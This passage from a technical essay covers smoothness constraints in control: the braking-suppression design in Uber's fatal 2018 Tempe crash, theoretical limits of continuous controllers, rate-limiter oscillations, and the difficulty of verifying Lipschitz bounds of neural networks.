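provided the car reaches full braking before it stops. Here this is 10.5 − 0.6 = 9.9 m. The first term dominates, so the cap costs about as much distance as reacting 0.7 seconds later. With a cap of 20 m/s³ the extra distance falls to 2.6 m.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Preliminary Report*, Uber said that it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

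NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the design in more detail and corrects some of the earlier figures. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. If the car could still avoid the collision within both limits after that second, it braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually, braking less hard than the 7 m/s² that the limits allowed.

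Uber wanted to stop its test cars from responding to false alarms with extreme manoeuvres, which can cause rear-end collisions. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

Suppose the car is subject to these rules and is travelling at 15 m/s when a stationary obstacle blocks the road. If the obstacle appears 26.5 m ahead, the car stops within the limits. If it appears 25.5 m ahead, the situation counts as an emergency, and the car drives on for a second. That leaves 10.5 m, which is too short for any permitted braking to prevent a collision. A one-metre difference in distance, or a one-metre sensor error, can therefore change the response from a complete stop to almost no braking. This is the same kind of over-reaction as in the example of the parked van,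 but here a rule meant to prevent erratic behaviour causes it.

In Tempe, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" several times within about a second, discarding her earlier positions each time, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. The car drove smoothly all this time, and the inconsistency between time steps was in its perception. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the suppression began. The alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

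The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how each restriction affected the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m away and already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn. If it had begun to brake harder at that moment, within its limits of 7 m/s² on deceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, it would have hit her at about 50 km/h. The impact speed would have been about 35 km/h with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, and about 28 km/h with no jerk limit. A slower car would also have given her more time to get out of its path.

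### What the investigators blamed

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had been streaming a video, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The report does not name the smoothness limits as a cause.

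The NTSB lists three contributing failures at Uber, which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture:

- poor procedures for assessing risk
- ineffective oversight of operators
- no adequate measures against the complacency that comes from supervising automation.

It adds two factors. The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee the testing.

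In a separate finding, the NTSB concluded that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, but objects that Uber had also removed other protection. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank two competing commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

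Uber later removed the suppression, let the car brake even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's system on, put a second person in the car, and changed the software to store an object's path and allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h at the time.

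In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software detected the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. From 72 km/h, the old limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ allow a stop in about 42 m, so the jerk limit would have made no difference with that much warning. It mattered in the actual crash because the rest of the system detected the danger so late.

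### An obstacle with two ways round

Early warning can't fully solve the problem when a car has to choose a side. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle in the middle of a wide road without stopping. Cars that start well to one side should pass on that side. Let *F*(*x*) be the sideways position, relative to the obstacle, of a car that started at *x* when it reaches the obstacle. If the controller is continuous and the car obeys ordinary physics, *F* is continuous. It is negative for starts on the far left and positive for starts on the far right, so it must be zero for some start in between, and a car that starts there hits the obstacle.

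With a Lipschitz bound, we can also calculate how many starts fail. Let the obstacle be 1 m wide and the car 1.8 m wide, so that the car's centre must pass at least 1.4 m from the obstacle's centre. Suppose that the controller sets the car's sideways speed, with a Lipschitz constant of *L* m/s per metre of sideways position. Two cars a distance *d* apart then separate at no more than *Ld* metres per second, so after *T* seconds they are at most *d*e^(*LT*) apart. A car that just passes on the left and one that just passes on the right end up 2.8 m apart, so they must have started at least 2.8e^(−*LT*) metres apart. Every start in the gap between them leads to a collision. With three seconds of warning, the results are as follows:

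| Lipschitz constant *L* | Narrowest possible band of failing starts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 62 cm |
| 1 per second | 14 cm |
| 2 per second | 7 mm |
| 5 per second | less than 0.001 mm |

The controller *u* = *Ly*, which steers away from the centre in proportion to the offset, achieves these widths exactly. Requiring continuity alone therefore rules out very little safe behaviour here, but a tight Lipschitz bound rules out a lot. More warning narrows the band but never eliminates it.

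In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of controller for this task. One was an ordinary continuous network. The other generated several weighted candidate actions and took the one with the highest weight, so its steering could jump from left to right. In simulation from random starts, both kinds seemed safe and earned similar rewards. The difference appeared only when they released the car on the centre line and 1 cm to either side of it. Near the centre, the continuous controllers averaged "left" and "right" into "straight ahead" and failed. Random testing had missed these failures because they occurred only within a very narrow band of starting positions.

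In tests, a real warehouse robot drove towards a square obstacle at 0.3 m/s. With the continuous controller, it avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With the other controller, it avoided the obstacle every time.

A continuous controller can avoid the problem by passing on the left from every starting position, so it never has to switch sides between one start and another. But a car that starts far to the right then has to cross in front of the whole obstacle, and Zou and colleagues prove that a continuous controller can't match the best one when the best one uses both sides. Sometimes no such compromise exists. For example, robots might start all around a pillar in a warehouse that has a single charging station. If every robot moves continuously towards the charger, the ring of robots must shrink towards one point, which it can't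 do without crossing the pillar. Zou and colleagues prove in general that no continuous controller is safe in this situation.

### Impossible without any obstacle

Control theorists had known of such limits for decades. In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag illustrates the pillar problem with a dog that must go round an obstacle to reach a cat, and derives it from a theorem of John Milnor. He then shows that a similar problem arises in open space if a vehicle can't move directly in some directions.

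His example is a shopping cart, which can roll and turn but can't slide sideways. If (*x*₁, *x*₂) is its position, θ its heading, *u*₁ its driving speed and *u*₂ its turning rate, then

*x*₁′ = *u*₁ cos θ, *x*₂′ = *u*₁ sin θ, θ′ = *u*₂.

The goal is to bring the cart to rest at the origin with θ = 0. A driver can do this from any start by turning and driving. But a theorem of Roger Brockett implies that no controller whose commands are a continuous function of the cart's current position and heading can do it stably, meaning without sometimes straying far from the goal on the way.

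Brockett's condition is that every sufficiently small velocity must be available somewhere near the goal. In one dimension, the controller must move the system right when it is left of the goal and left when it is right of it, so by continuity it produces every small velocity in between. For higher dimensions, Sontag sketches an argument that uses the fact that a stable goal has a region around it whose boundary every trajectory crosses inwards. Subtracting a small enough constant velocity *p* from the motion everywhere still leaves trajectories crossing the boundary inwards. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a point of rest inside the region, and the original velocity at that point is *p*.

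For the cart, let *p* be a slow sideways slide, with *x*₁′ = 0, *x*₂′ = 0.01 and θ′ = 0. Near the goal cos θ isn't zero, so *x*₁′ = 0 requires *u*₁ = 0. But then *x*₂′ is also 0, so the cart can't make this slide and the condition fails. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) points out that the theorem needs only a continuous controller with unique trajectories, so it applies to networks with corners in their response. Some systems meet the condition but still have no continuous stabilising controller. Christopherson (2026) discusses a stronger condition that Jean-Michel Coron published in 1989.

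A Lipschitz bound can also rule out a goal that a continuous controller reaches. Sontag gives the system

*x*′ = *x* + *u*³,

in which the state drifts away from zero by itself and small commands have almost no effect. The controller *u* = −∛(2*x*) turns this into *x*′ = −*x*, which settles at zero. Its slope at zero is infinite, however. If a controller has a Lipschitz constant *L* and gives no command at the goal, then |*u*| is at most *L*|*x*|, so for positive *x* the motion satisfies *x*′ ≥ *x* − *L*³*x*³. This is positive whenever *x* is below 1/*L*^1.5. With *L* = 4, any small positive deviation grows to at least 0.125, and with *L* = 1 it grows to at least 1.

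In *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems by Gain-Limited Feedback Laws*, Christopherson and Jafari (2026) derive a general condition that a system must meet for a controller of limited gain to stabilise it, and use this condition to rule out such controllers for broad classes of systems.

### Buridan's Principle

A jump in the software may not fully solve the problem of the obstacle, because software runs on physical machines. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no physical mechanism can guarantee a choice between two distinct decisions within a fixed time when its input varies continuously. The name comes from the philosopher Buridan's donkey, which starves halfway between two bales of hay.

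His modern example is a car at an unguarded railway crossing. When the train comes, the car will be on the far side if it arrived long before the train, and on the near side if it arrives after the train. Since the car's position at that moment depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times leave the car on the track. Resolving to stop whenever the choice is unclear only adds another decision, because the driver must then decide whether the choice is unclear.

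The same difficulty arises whenever a computer converts a continuous signal into a 0 or a 1. A circuit can hover between the two, and other circuits may then disagree about which value it holds. In practice, designers solve this by giving the circuit more time to settle, because in a well-designed circuit the probability that it is still hovering falls exponentially with time. The discontinuous controllers of Zou and colleagues therefore also have starting states from which they fail, in principle, but far too few to matter.

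Lamport also considers a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. If the car may stop, it can slow down continuously, by an amount that depends on how close its path comes to the tree. The car then never hits the tree, although it might wait in front of it for a while. Even a continuous controller can therefore be safe here, but the car needs room to stop, and a jerk limit increases the room required.

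### Memory, randomness and time

A controller that jumps between left and right can chatter at the switching point. In Sontag's example, a vehicle on a circle heads for a goal at the bottom, moving clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left. If sensor errors repeatedly put its measured position on the wrong side of the top, the vehicle never leaves the top. A minimum dwell time in each direction prevents this.

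A dwell time requires memory. Sontag's general theorem covers systems that some sequence of commands can bring to the goal from any start. A discontinuous controller can bring such a system close to the goal if measurement errors are small compared with the time between decisions. The system becomes unstable if decisions come too rarely, and noise causes chattering if they come too often. Memory doesn't help a continuous controller with the obstacle, because the car's final position still depends continuously on where it started if the controller's memory starts out the same each time.

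Randomness changes which starts are dangerous but doesn't remove the danger. The controller with *L* = 2 has a 7 mm band of failing starts. If we shift the point where it divides left from right by a random amount within a 1 m range before each run, no start in the middle of the road always fails, but each start in that range fails in about 0.7% of runs. Averaged over starts spread evenly across the road, the risk is the same as before. Lamport makes the same point about a ball on a knife edge, where random vibrations are as likely to keep a badly placed ball balanced as to make it fall.

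Tossing a coin to choose the side to pass on, regardless of the car's position, would work if there was room to cross over. But it would send half the cars from the far left round the right side. If the controller tossed the coin only when the car was near the middle, it would first have to decide whether the car was near the middle.

Letting the controller depend on time does help the shopping cart. Sontag cites Coron's result that continuous, time-dependent controllers can stabilise a broad class of vehicles that stay still unless driven. The idea resembles parallel parking, in which a car that can't slide sideways reaches the space by moving back and forth while it steers. Time dependence doesn't help with the obstacle, for the same reason that memory doesn't.

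### When a rate limiter causes the oscillation

Clipping each command guarantees an action-rate limit, but it also delays the action. Suppose a pilot moves the stick back and forth once a second, commanding an aircraft's control surface to swing between +20 and −20 degrees, and the surface can turn at no more than 40 degrees per second. It can turn only 20 degrees in half a second, so it swings between +10 and −10. The surface keeps rising until the command has fallen back to +10, a sixth of a second after the command peaked. This is a phase lag of 60 degrees.

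The phase lag depends on the size of the command. A swing of ±5 degrees never exceeds the limit, so it causes no lag, while a swing of ±40 degrees causes a lag of 76 degrees. The control system of an unstable fighter aircraft typically tolerates about 45 degrees of extra lag, so the aircraft can handle normally until the pilot makes one large correction, and then start to oscillate. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) calls the onset of this oscillation "cliff-like".

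A small example shows the cliff without a pilot. Let a vehicle's deviation from its path, in metres, grow by 10% at every step unless the controller corrects it:

*x*(*t*+1) = 1.1*x*(*t*) + 0.1*u*(*t*).

With *u* = −11*x*, the deviation vanishes in one step from any start. If *u* instead begins at 0 and can change by at most 1 per step, a vehicle that starts with a deviation of 1 m overshoots to −0.73 m, swings back to 0.49 m and soon settles. From 2 m, the swings grow to −2.5 and then 4.4 m, after which the vehicle moves away from its path and never returns. When the vehicle crosses its path, the limit prevents the large correction from shrinking quickly enough, and the remaining correction pushes the vehicle out on the other side. A looser limit of 22 per step would have let the controller remove the 2 m deviation in one step.

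Sweden lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections come too late and worsen the motion they are meant to stop. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigators SHK, records that one crashed on 8 August 1993 at Långholmen in Stockholm. FlightGlobal reports that extreme stick movements could saturate the aircraft's computers. This, together with the limited speed of the control surfaces, delayed the response and led to the oscillations. The manufacturer added filters that restrict the effect of stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed.

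Engineers can also change the limiter. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) describes limiters that remove much of the delay but introduce a small temporary error after rapid reversals. In the stick example, an ideal limiter of this kind would reverse the surface when the command reverses, instead of when the surface and the command meet. The surface would still swing by only 10 degrees and obey the limit of 40 degrees per second, but it would no longer lag.

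## How hard is it to verify smoothness of the network alone?

A rate limiter enforces its limit by comparing each command with the previous one. A Lipschitz bound also covers pairs of readings that never occur in the same run, so comparing commands as they arrive can't guarantee it. The bound has to be proved from the network's weights, which can be infeasible even for a network of ordinary size.

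The difficulty depends first on how many runs of the network the property compares. To check that the steering never exceeds 20 degrees, a verification program searches for one reading that breaks the rule, which means searching over four numbers if there are four sensors. To check that readings within 0.01 of each other never change the steering by more than half a degree, it has to search for a pair of readings, so it searches over eight numbers and evaluates the network twice. For a Lipschitz bound, the program can avoid the second reading by using the Jacobian, but then it has to analyse how the network's derivatives are calculated as well as its action.

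### Two copies of the network

Most verification programs accept one network, a box of possible inputs and a condition on the output. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to put a tolerance into this form by building a larger network around the original:

1. The inputs are a reading *o* and a shift τ, with every component of τ between −δ and δ.
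2. The first layers compute a second reading *o*′ by adding τ to *o* and clipping the result to the permitted region.
3. One copy of the controller receives *o*, and another copy with the same weights receives *o*′.
4. The last layers compute *m* = ε − ‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′)‖, using the maximum norm.

The tolerance holds exactly when *m* is never negative. The added layers compute only maxima and absolute values, which ReLUs can express, since max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) and |*a*| = max(*a*, −*a*). The input to the verification program is therefore an ordinary network with one output.

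For a Lipschitz bound, the inputs are two free readings and the output is

*m* = *L*‖*o* − *o*′‖ − ‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′)‖.

In this version, *m* is exactly zero when the two readings are equal, however smooth the controller is. Most programs use slightly pessimistic bounds, so they may compute a negative number near such pairs and fail to finish the proof. The tolerance avoids this problem by making *m* = ε for equal readings, which leaves some room for error.

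The second copy also doubles the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero), and the network is linear wherever the pattern of on and off ReLUs stays the same. Twenty ReLUs have about a million possible patterns, and forty have about a trillion. Boetius and Leue did not test their construction. They note that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle such properties, but that specialised methods have since succeeded on some networks.

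With few inputs, one copy of the network can be enough. If four sensor readings are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, overlapping boxes 0.02 wide that start 0.01 apart in each direction can cover the whole input region. Any two inputs within 0.01 of each other share a box, so if the steering varies by at most half a degree inside every box, the tolerance holds everywhere. This test is stricter than necessary, because a box also contains inputs 0.02 apart. Covering the region takes 99⁴ boxes, or about 96 million, so at a millisecond per box the proof takes 27 hours on one processor. With a fifth sensor it takes 110 days.

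### What the hardness results cover

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum that the neurons can produce. Suppose three neurons contribute (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 1). Switching on all three gives (1, 5), with length 5.10. Switching off the first gives (−2, 5), with length 5.39, which is the maximum if some input produces that combination. Three neurons have only eight combinations to check, but each additional neuron doubles that number.

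Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer (two layers of weights). An algorithm that could do it for every such network in polynomial time would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that it is hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant to within a factor of two, which an engineer might accept, at least for the maximum norm and the norm that adds up the absolute values of the components. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural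 Network Verification*, credit that paper and their own work from 2025 with a related result, that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with three layers of weights.

Their newer results concern the number of inputs, *d*. A network with ℓ layers and at most *n* neurons in each hidden layer has on the order of *n*^((ℓ−1)*d*) linear regions, and a program can find the Lipschitz constant by checking each one. With three layers and 50 neurons per hidden layer, there are about 6 million regions for two inputs and about 40 trillion for four. Froese and colleagues prove that, under the same kind of assumption, no algorithm can do essentially better on all networks, because the exponent has to grow with the number of inputs. Even for a fixed number of inputs, the problem is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow.

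They also identify an easier class, networks whose output is a convex function of the inputs. For these, a fast algorithm can find the steepest slope if the size of an input change is measured by adding up the absolute values of its components. With this norm, the steepest change comes from moving a single input, and the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line. The algorithm therefore only needs the slopes far out in both directions for each input, or eight slopes for four sensors. But a convex function with an upper limit everywhere is constant, so this class excludes any controller whose steering levels off at full lock.

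Bounding a single output is also hard in theory. According to Froese and colleagues, approximating a network's largest output within any factor is NP-hard, even with two layers. The two-copy problem is harder in practice because it is a similar but larger problem.

### Why a particular network may be easier

A hardness result means that every fast algorithm fails on some networks. The proofs construct these networks with weights that encode a difficult puzzle, and there is no reason to expect training on driving data to produce such weights. Many ReLUs also stay on or stay off throughout the region of inputs being verified. Fukuda and colleagues counted the ReLUs that could still switch in a pair of networks that recognise handwritten digits and together have 2,068 ReLUs. When only an eighth of the pixels could vary, an average of 17 ReLUs could switch, which leaves about 130,000 on/off patterns.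 When all the pixels could vary, 406 could switch, and the number of patterns has 123 digits. Checking the same network exhaustively can therefore be easy or infeasible, depending on the region.

Designers can also avoid the search by building the bound into the network. The layers of the pendulum controller described earlier keep *L* at or below 4 whatever weights training produces. For networks without such a guarantee, several methods compute an upper bound on *L*, and they differ greatly in speed and accuracy.

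### From products of norms to semidefinite programming

Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices takes the least computation of any method for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. Each matrix multiplies the distance between two signals by at most its norm, and a ReLU never increases that distance, so the whole network multiplies it by at most the product of the norms.

The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) shows how loose a bound the product of the layer norms can be. Its output is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The first layer copies *x* into two neurons, and the second subtracts one neuron from the other. Each layer has norm √2, so the bound is 2. The product reflects only how much each layer can stretch a difference, and doesn't account for the two contributions cancelling.

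Scaman and Virmaux measured the error on trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, a search over a fine grid gives a good estimate of the true constant. They compared this estimate with the norm product and their own method, SeqLip.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
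| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

If a regulation required a constant below 10, the networks with four, five and seven layers would probably meet it, but neither method could prove this. The error of the norm product grows with depth because each layer adds its own overestimate.

SeqLip considers neighbouring matrices together with the ReLUs between them, and looks for the combination of on and off ReLUs that most amplifies a difference between inputs. For ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), the worst combination has one neuron on and the other off, which gives a bound of 1. The program can try every combination for layers of up to about 20 neurons, but it uses an approximate search for larger ones, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

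Semidefinite programming considers all the layers at once. If a ReLU's input differs by *u* between two runs, its output differs by some *v* between 0 and *u*, so *v*(*u* − *v*) is never negative. The method multiplies each such expression by a non-negative weight, adds them up, and looks for the smallest *L* for which the total proves the Lipschitz bound. For ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), let *u* be the difference between the two inputs and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the differences between the neurons' outputs. Then

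*u*² − (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² = 2*v*₁(*u* − *v*₁) + 2*v*₂(*u* − *v*₂) + (*u* − *v*₁ − *v*₂)².

Nothing on the right is negative, so |*v*₁ − *v*₂| ≤ |*u*|, which is a Lipschitz bound of 1. The inequalities can't give a smaller bound, because they also allow *v*₁ = *u* and *v*₂ = 0, even though the two neurons always respond in the same way.

### Local bounds and exact encoding

These three methods give bounds that hold for all inputs. A designer who needs a bound only for a limited region can use that region to narrow down the possible slopes of the ReLUs. The program FastLip starts from the range of each network input and computes a range for each neuron's input, layer by layer. If a neuron's range is entirely positive, its ReLU has slope 1. If the range is entirely negative, the slope is 0, and otherwise it could be either. FastLip then combines these slopes with the weights to get a range for every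 entry of the Jacobian.

For ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) with *x* between 1 and 2, both slopes are 1 and the bound is 0, which is correct. With *x* between −1 and 1, each slope can be 0 or 1, and the bound is 1. Splitting this region at zero makes the bound 0 on each half. In a convex region, the overall constant is the largest of the constants for the pieces, so splitting is a general way to tighten local bounds, though it requires more calculations.

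Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly with mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets a variable *b* that equals 1 when it is on. If its input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *h*, four inequalities determine its output *y*:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *hb*, *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *b*).

The inequalities force *y* to equal *z* when *b* = 1 and to equal 0 when *b* = 0. Similar inequalities multiply the derivatives by *b*, so the whole Jacobian becomes part of the problem. A solver searches for the values that maximise the Jacobian's norm. The search can take exponential time, but the solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. Allowing *b* to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program that is much faster to solve but has a looser bound.

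Even this method returns 1 for ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), which is always zero. It lets a ReLU be on or off when its input is exactly zero, and here both inputs reach zero together, so the solver can treat one ReLU as on and the other as off. The proof that the method is exact assumes such coincidences don't occur. For the slightly different network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.001), 1 is the correct answer, because the slope is 1 between 0 and 0.001. But this network's output never exceeds 0.001, so it would satisfy any tolerance with ε above 0.001.

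Jordan and Dimakis compared all these methods on two kinds of network. The first has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and they computed its Lipschitz constant for images close to a given image. The second has ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons, and they computed the constant over its whole input range. The percentages show how far each result was above the exact constant.

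| Method | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic data: time | Synthetic data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |
| SeqLip | 0.02 s | 120% | 0.02 s | 99% |
| Semidefinite programming (LipSDP) | 21 s | 114% | 2.7 s | 39% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| Linear program | 0.2 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| Exact mixed-integer program | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |

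The local methods do best on the digits, where the region is small. When the region is the whole input range, semidefinite programming gives the tightest of the fast, guaranteed bounds. LipSDP is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it handles only the Euclidean norm and covers all inputs, while the exact constants use another norm and a limited region. The exact method took over a minute on average for networks with 60 hidden neurons, and the times varied widely. Jordan and Dimakis conclude that exact results are not feasible for networks with millions of parameters.

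Loose bounds can also mislead engineers about which training method works. In one experiment, the estimates moved further from the exact Lipschitz constant as training progressed. The exact values showed that a common penalty on large weights had increased the network's constant compared with using no penalty.

### Branch and bound on pairs of networks

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, a program that verifies tolerances by tracking the differences between two runs of the network. At the inputs, each difference lies between −δ and δ. From these ranges and the first layer's weights, SABRE computes ranges for the differences between the neurons' inputs. Since a ReLU never enlarges a difference, it can then bound the differences between the neurons' outputs. It repeats this for every layer. If the final difference can't exceed ε, the tolerance holds.

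If the range is too wide, the program produces a pair of readings that might violate the tolerance and runs the real network on both. If they do violate it, the network fails the check. Otherwise the program picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is higher in the first run and one where it is higher in the second. The ranges are narrower in each case. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a violation or run out of time. This strategy is called branch and bound.

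SABRE ran only on the problems that RaVeN, an earlier program without splitting, could not solve, so the table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many the two programs solved in total.

| Task | Neurons | Time limit | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 7 min | 230 | 42 | 109 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 min | 156 | 31 | 85 |
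| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 min | 156 | 23 | 50 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 30–120 min | 158 | 10 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30–120 min | 117 | 9 | 42 |

Splitting more than doubled the number of solved problems, but 498 of the 817 remained open. The racing network that was too large for verifiers in 2018 had 1,800 hidden units, which is within this size range. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the image tasks cover very small regions. In the digit and photograph tasks, both images must be within 12 brightness levels (out of 256) of a given image and within 3 levels of each other. Only the collision-avoidance tasks, which use networks with five inputs and 305 neurons, cover regions from a system's operating range, and more than half of these tasks remained open.

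Earlier branch-and-bound programs split on whether a single neuron is on or off. On the collision-avoidance network, two versions of this approach solved only 12 and 9 of the problems that RaVeN had left unsolved, while SABRE solved 67. They did better than SABRE on the photographs, solving 28 and 31 problems to its 23, mainly when the two images were very close together. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of undecided ReLUs in that network.

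SABRE can also fail however long it runs. In the earlier example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), suppose *x* is between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1. If *x* is 0.1 higher in the first run, each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.1 higher. The program allows for one output rising by 0.1 while the other stays the same, so its bound on the final difference stays at 0.1. Splitting on the sign of the difference doesn't help, because the sign doesn't show whether the neurons are on. Splitting on the state of each neuron in each run would settle the question.

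### The 2025 verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the field's annual comparison of verification programs, in which seven programs competed on 25 sets of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast range calculations on graphics processors with branch and bound. The newest relational verifier therefore uses the same approach that leads for ordinary properties.

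The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest classifies photographs, and its tasks concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters. The competition may also include networks that no program can verify, since the organisers allow timeouts, which score no points.

A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. This discourages unsound programs, but false proofs can still go undetected. When two programs disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, and without one the judges accept the claimed proof. One competitor, SobolBox, relies on sampling and can declare a property true without a proof. A high ranking in the competition therefore doesn't guarantee that a program's proofs are sound, which depends on how it reaches its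 verdicts.

The competition does include a relational property, one that compares two runs of a network. Some of its networks estimate how many records a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream, and for these a larger input should produce a larger output. This property limits the direction in which the output may change but allows a jump of any size. Boetius and Leue observe that most verification work still concerns small regions around known inputs.

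Another set of tasks comes closer to smoothness with only one copy of the network, a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers describing the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. The task is to prove that the combined network's output stays between two parallel linear functions within a given region. If these lie *w* apart and have slope *K*, then any two outputs in the region differ by at most *K* times the distance between the inputs, plus *w*. This is the same Lipschitz bound with an allowance for jumps that a tolerance implies. The competition's file format can't express an output limit that depends on the input, so the designers passed the inputs through to the output layer.

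### An aerospace case

Aircraft makers have reason to want such proofs because certification authorities must approve safety-critical software before it flies. Collins Aerospace contributed a set of tasks to the competition to bring verification researchers closer to this problem. According to the company's description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, assessing correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that a trained network has no unintended functions.

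The networks estimate how long a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Each takes 400 to 800 sensor values collected over time and has between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. A stability requirement limits how much the estimate can change when 2 to 16 of the values in a recorded input vary by 5 to 40%. Another requirement concerns the direction in which the estimate changes when values shift by 5 to 20%. A third kind requires inputs in certain ranges to give an estimate in a certain range.

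The stability requirement compares each altered input with one fixed recording, so a program can calculate the estimate for that recording in advance and needs only one copy of the network. This makes the check feasible for networks far larger than those that SABRE handled, but it covers only inputs close to the chosen recordings, and the estimate can still jump between two recordings. The box method, which takes 27 hours to cover every pair of readings from four sensors, can't check the inputs in between, because with 400 inputs, even splitting each input's range in two would make 2⁴⁰⁰ boxes.

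## How hard is it to verify smoothness over time, with the network in the loop?

Proving a rate limit for a controller that sees only the current observation requires a model of the physical system; checking every possible input of the network is not enough. The limit applies to the difference between π(*o*ₜ₊₁) and π(*o*ₜ), and *o*ₜ₊₁ depends on how the machine responded to the action *a*ₜ. Suppose the cart on a track has no delay and uses the controller *u* = −5*x*. Its position changes by 0.1*u* per step, so from 1 m it moves to 0.5 m, and its command changes from −5 to −2.5 m/s. With the same controller, a cart that moves three times as far for the same command goes from 1 m to −0.5 m, and its command changes from −5 to 2.5 m/s. Under a limit of 4 m/s per step, the original cart passes and the faster one fails, although the controller and its Lipschitz constant are the same.

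### Adding the past to the state

Programs that verify closed loops usually check a condition on one state at a time, such as "the car is in its lane". But most smoothness requirements compare several steps, so the usual solution is to add the relevant past values to the state.

| Requirement | What it compares | What to add to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the action itself | nothing | nothing |
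| Action-rate limit | 2 successive actions | the previous action |
| Limit on second differences | 3 successive actions | the last 2 actions |
| Half-second limit, at ten steps per second | the current action and the one 5 steps earlier | the last 5 actions |
| Jerk computed from positions | 4 successive positions | the last 3 positions |
| Temporal consistency over *n* changes | 2 actions and *n* + 1 observations | the previous action and the last *n* observations |
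| Minimum dwell time | the current and previous options, and the time since the last switch | the previous option and a step counter |

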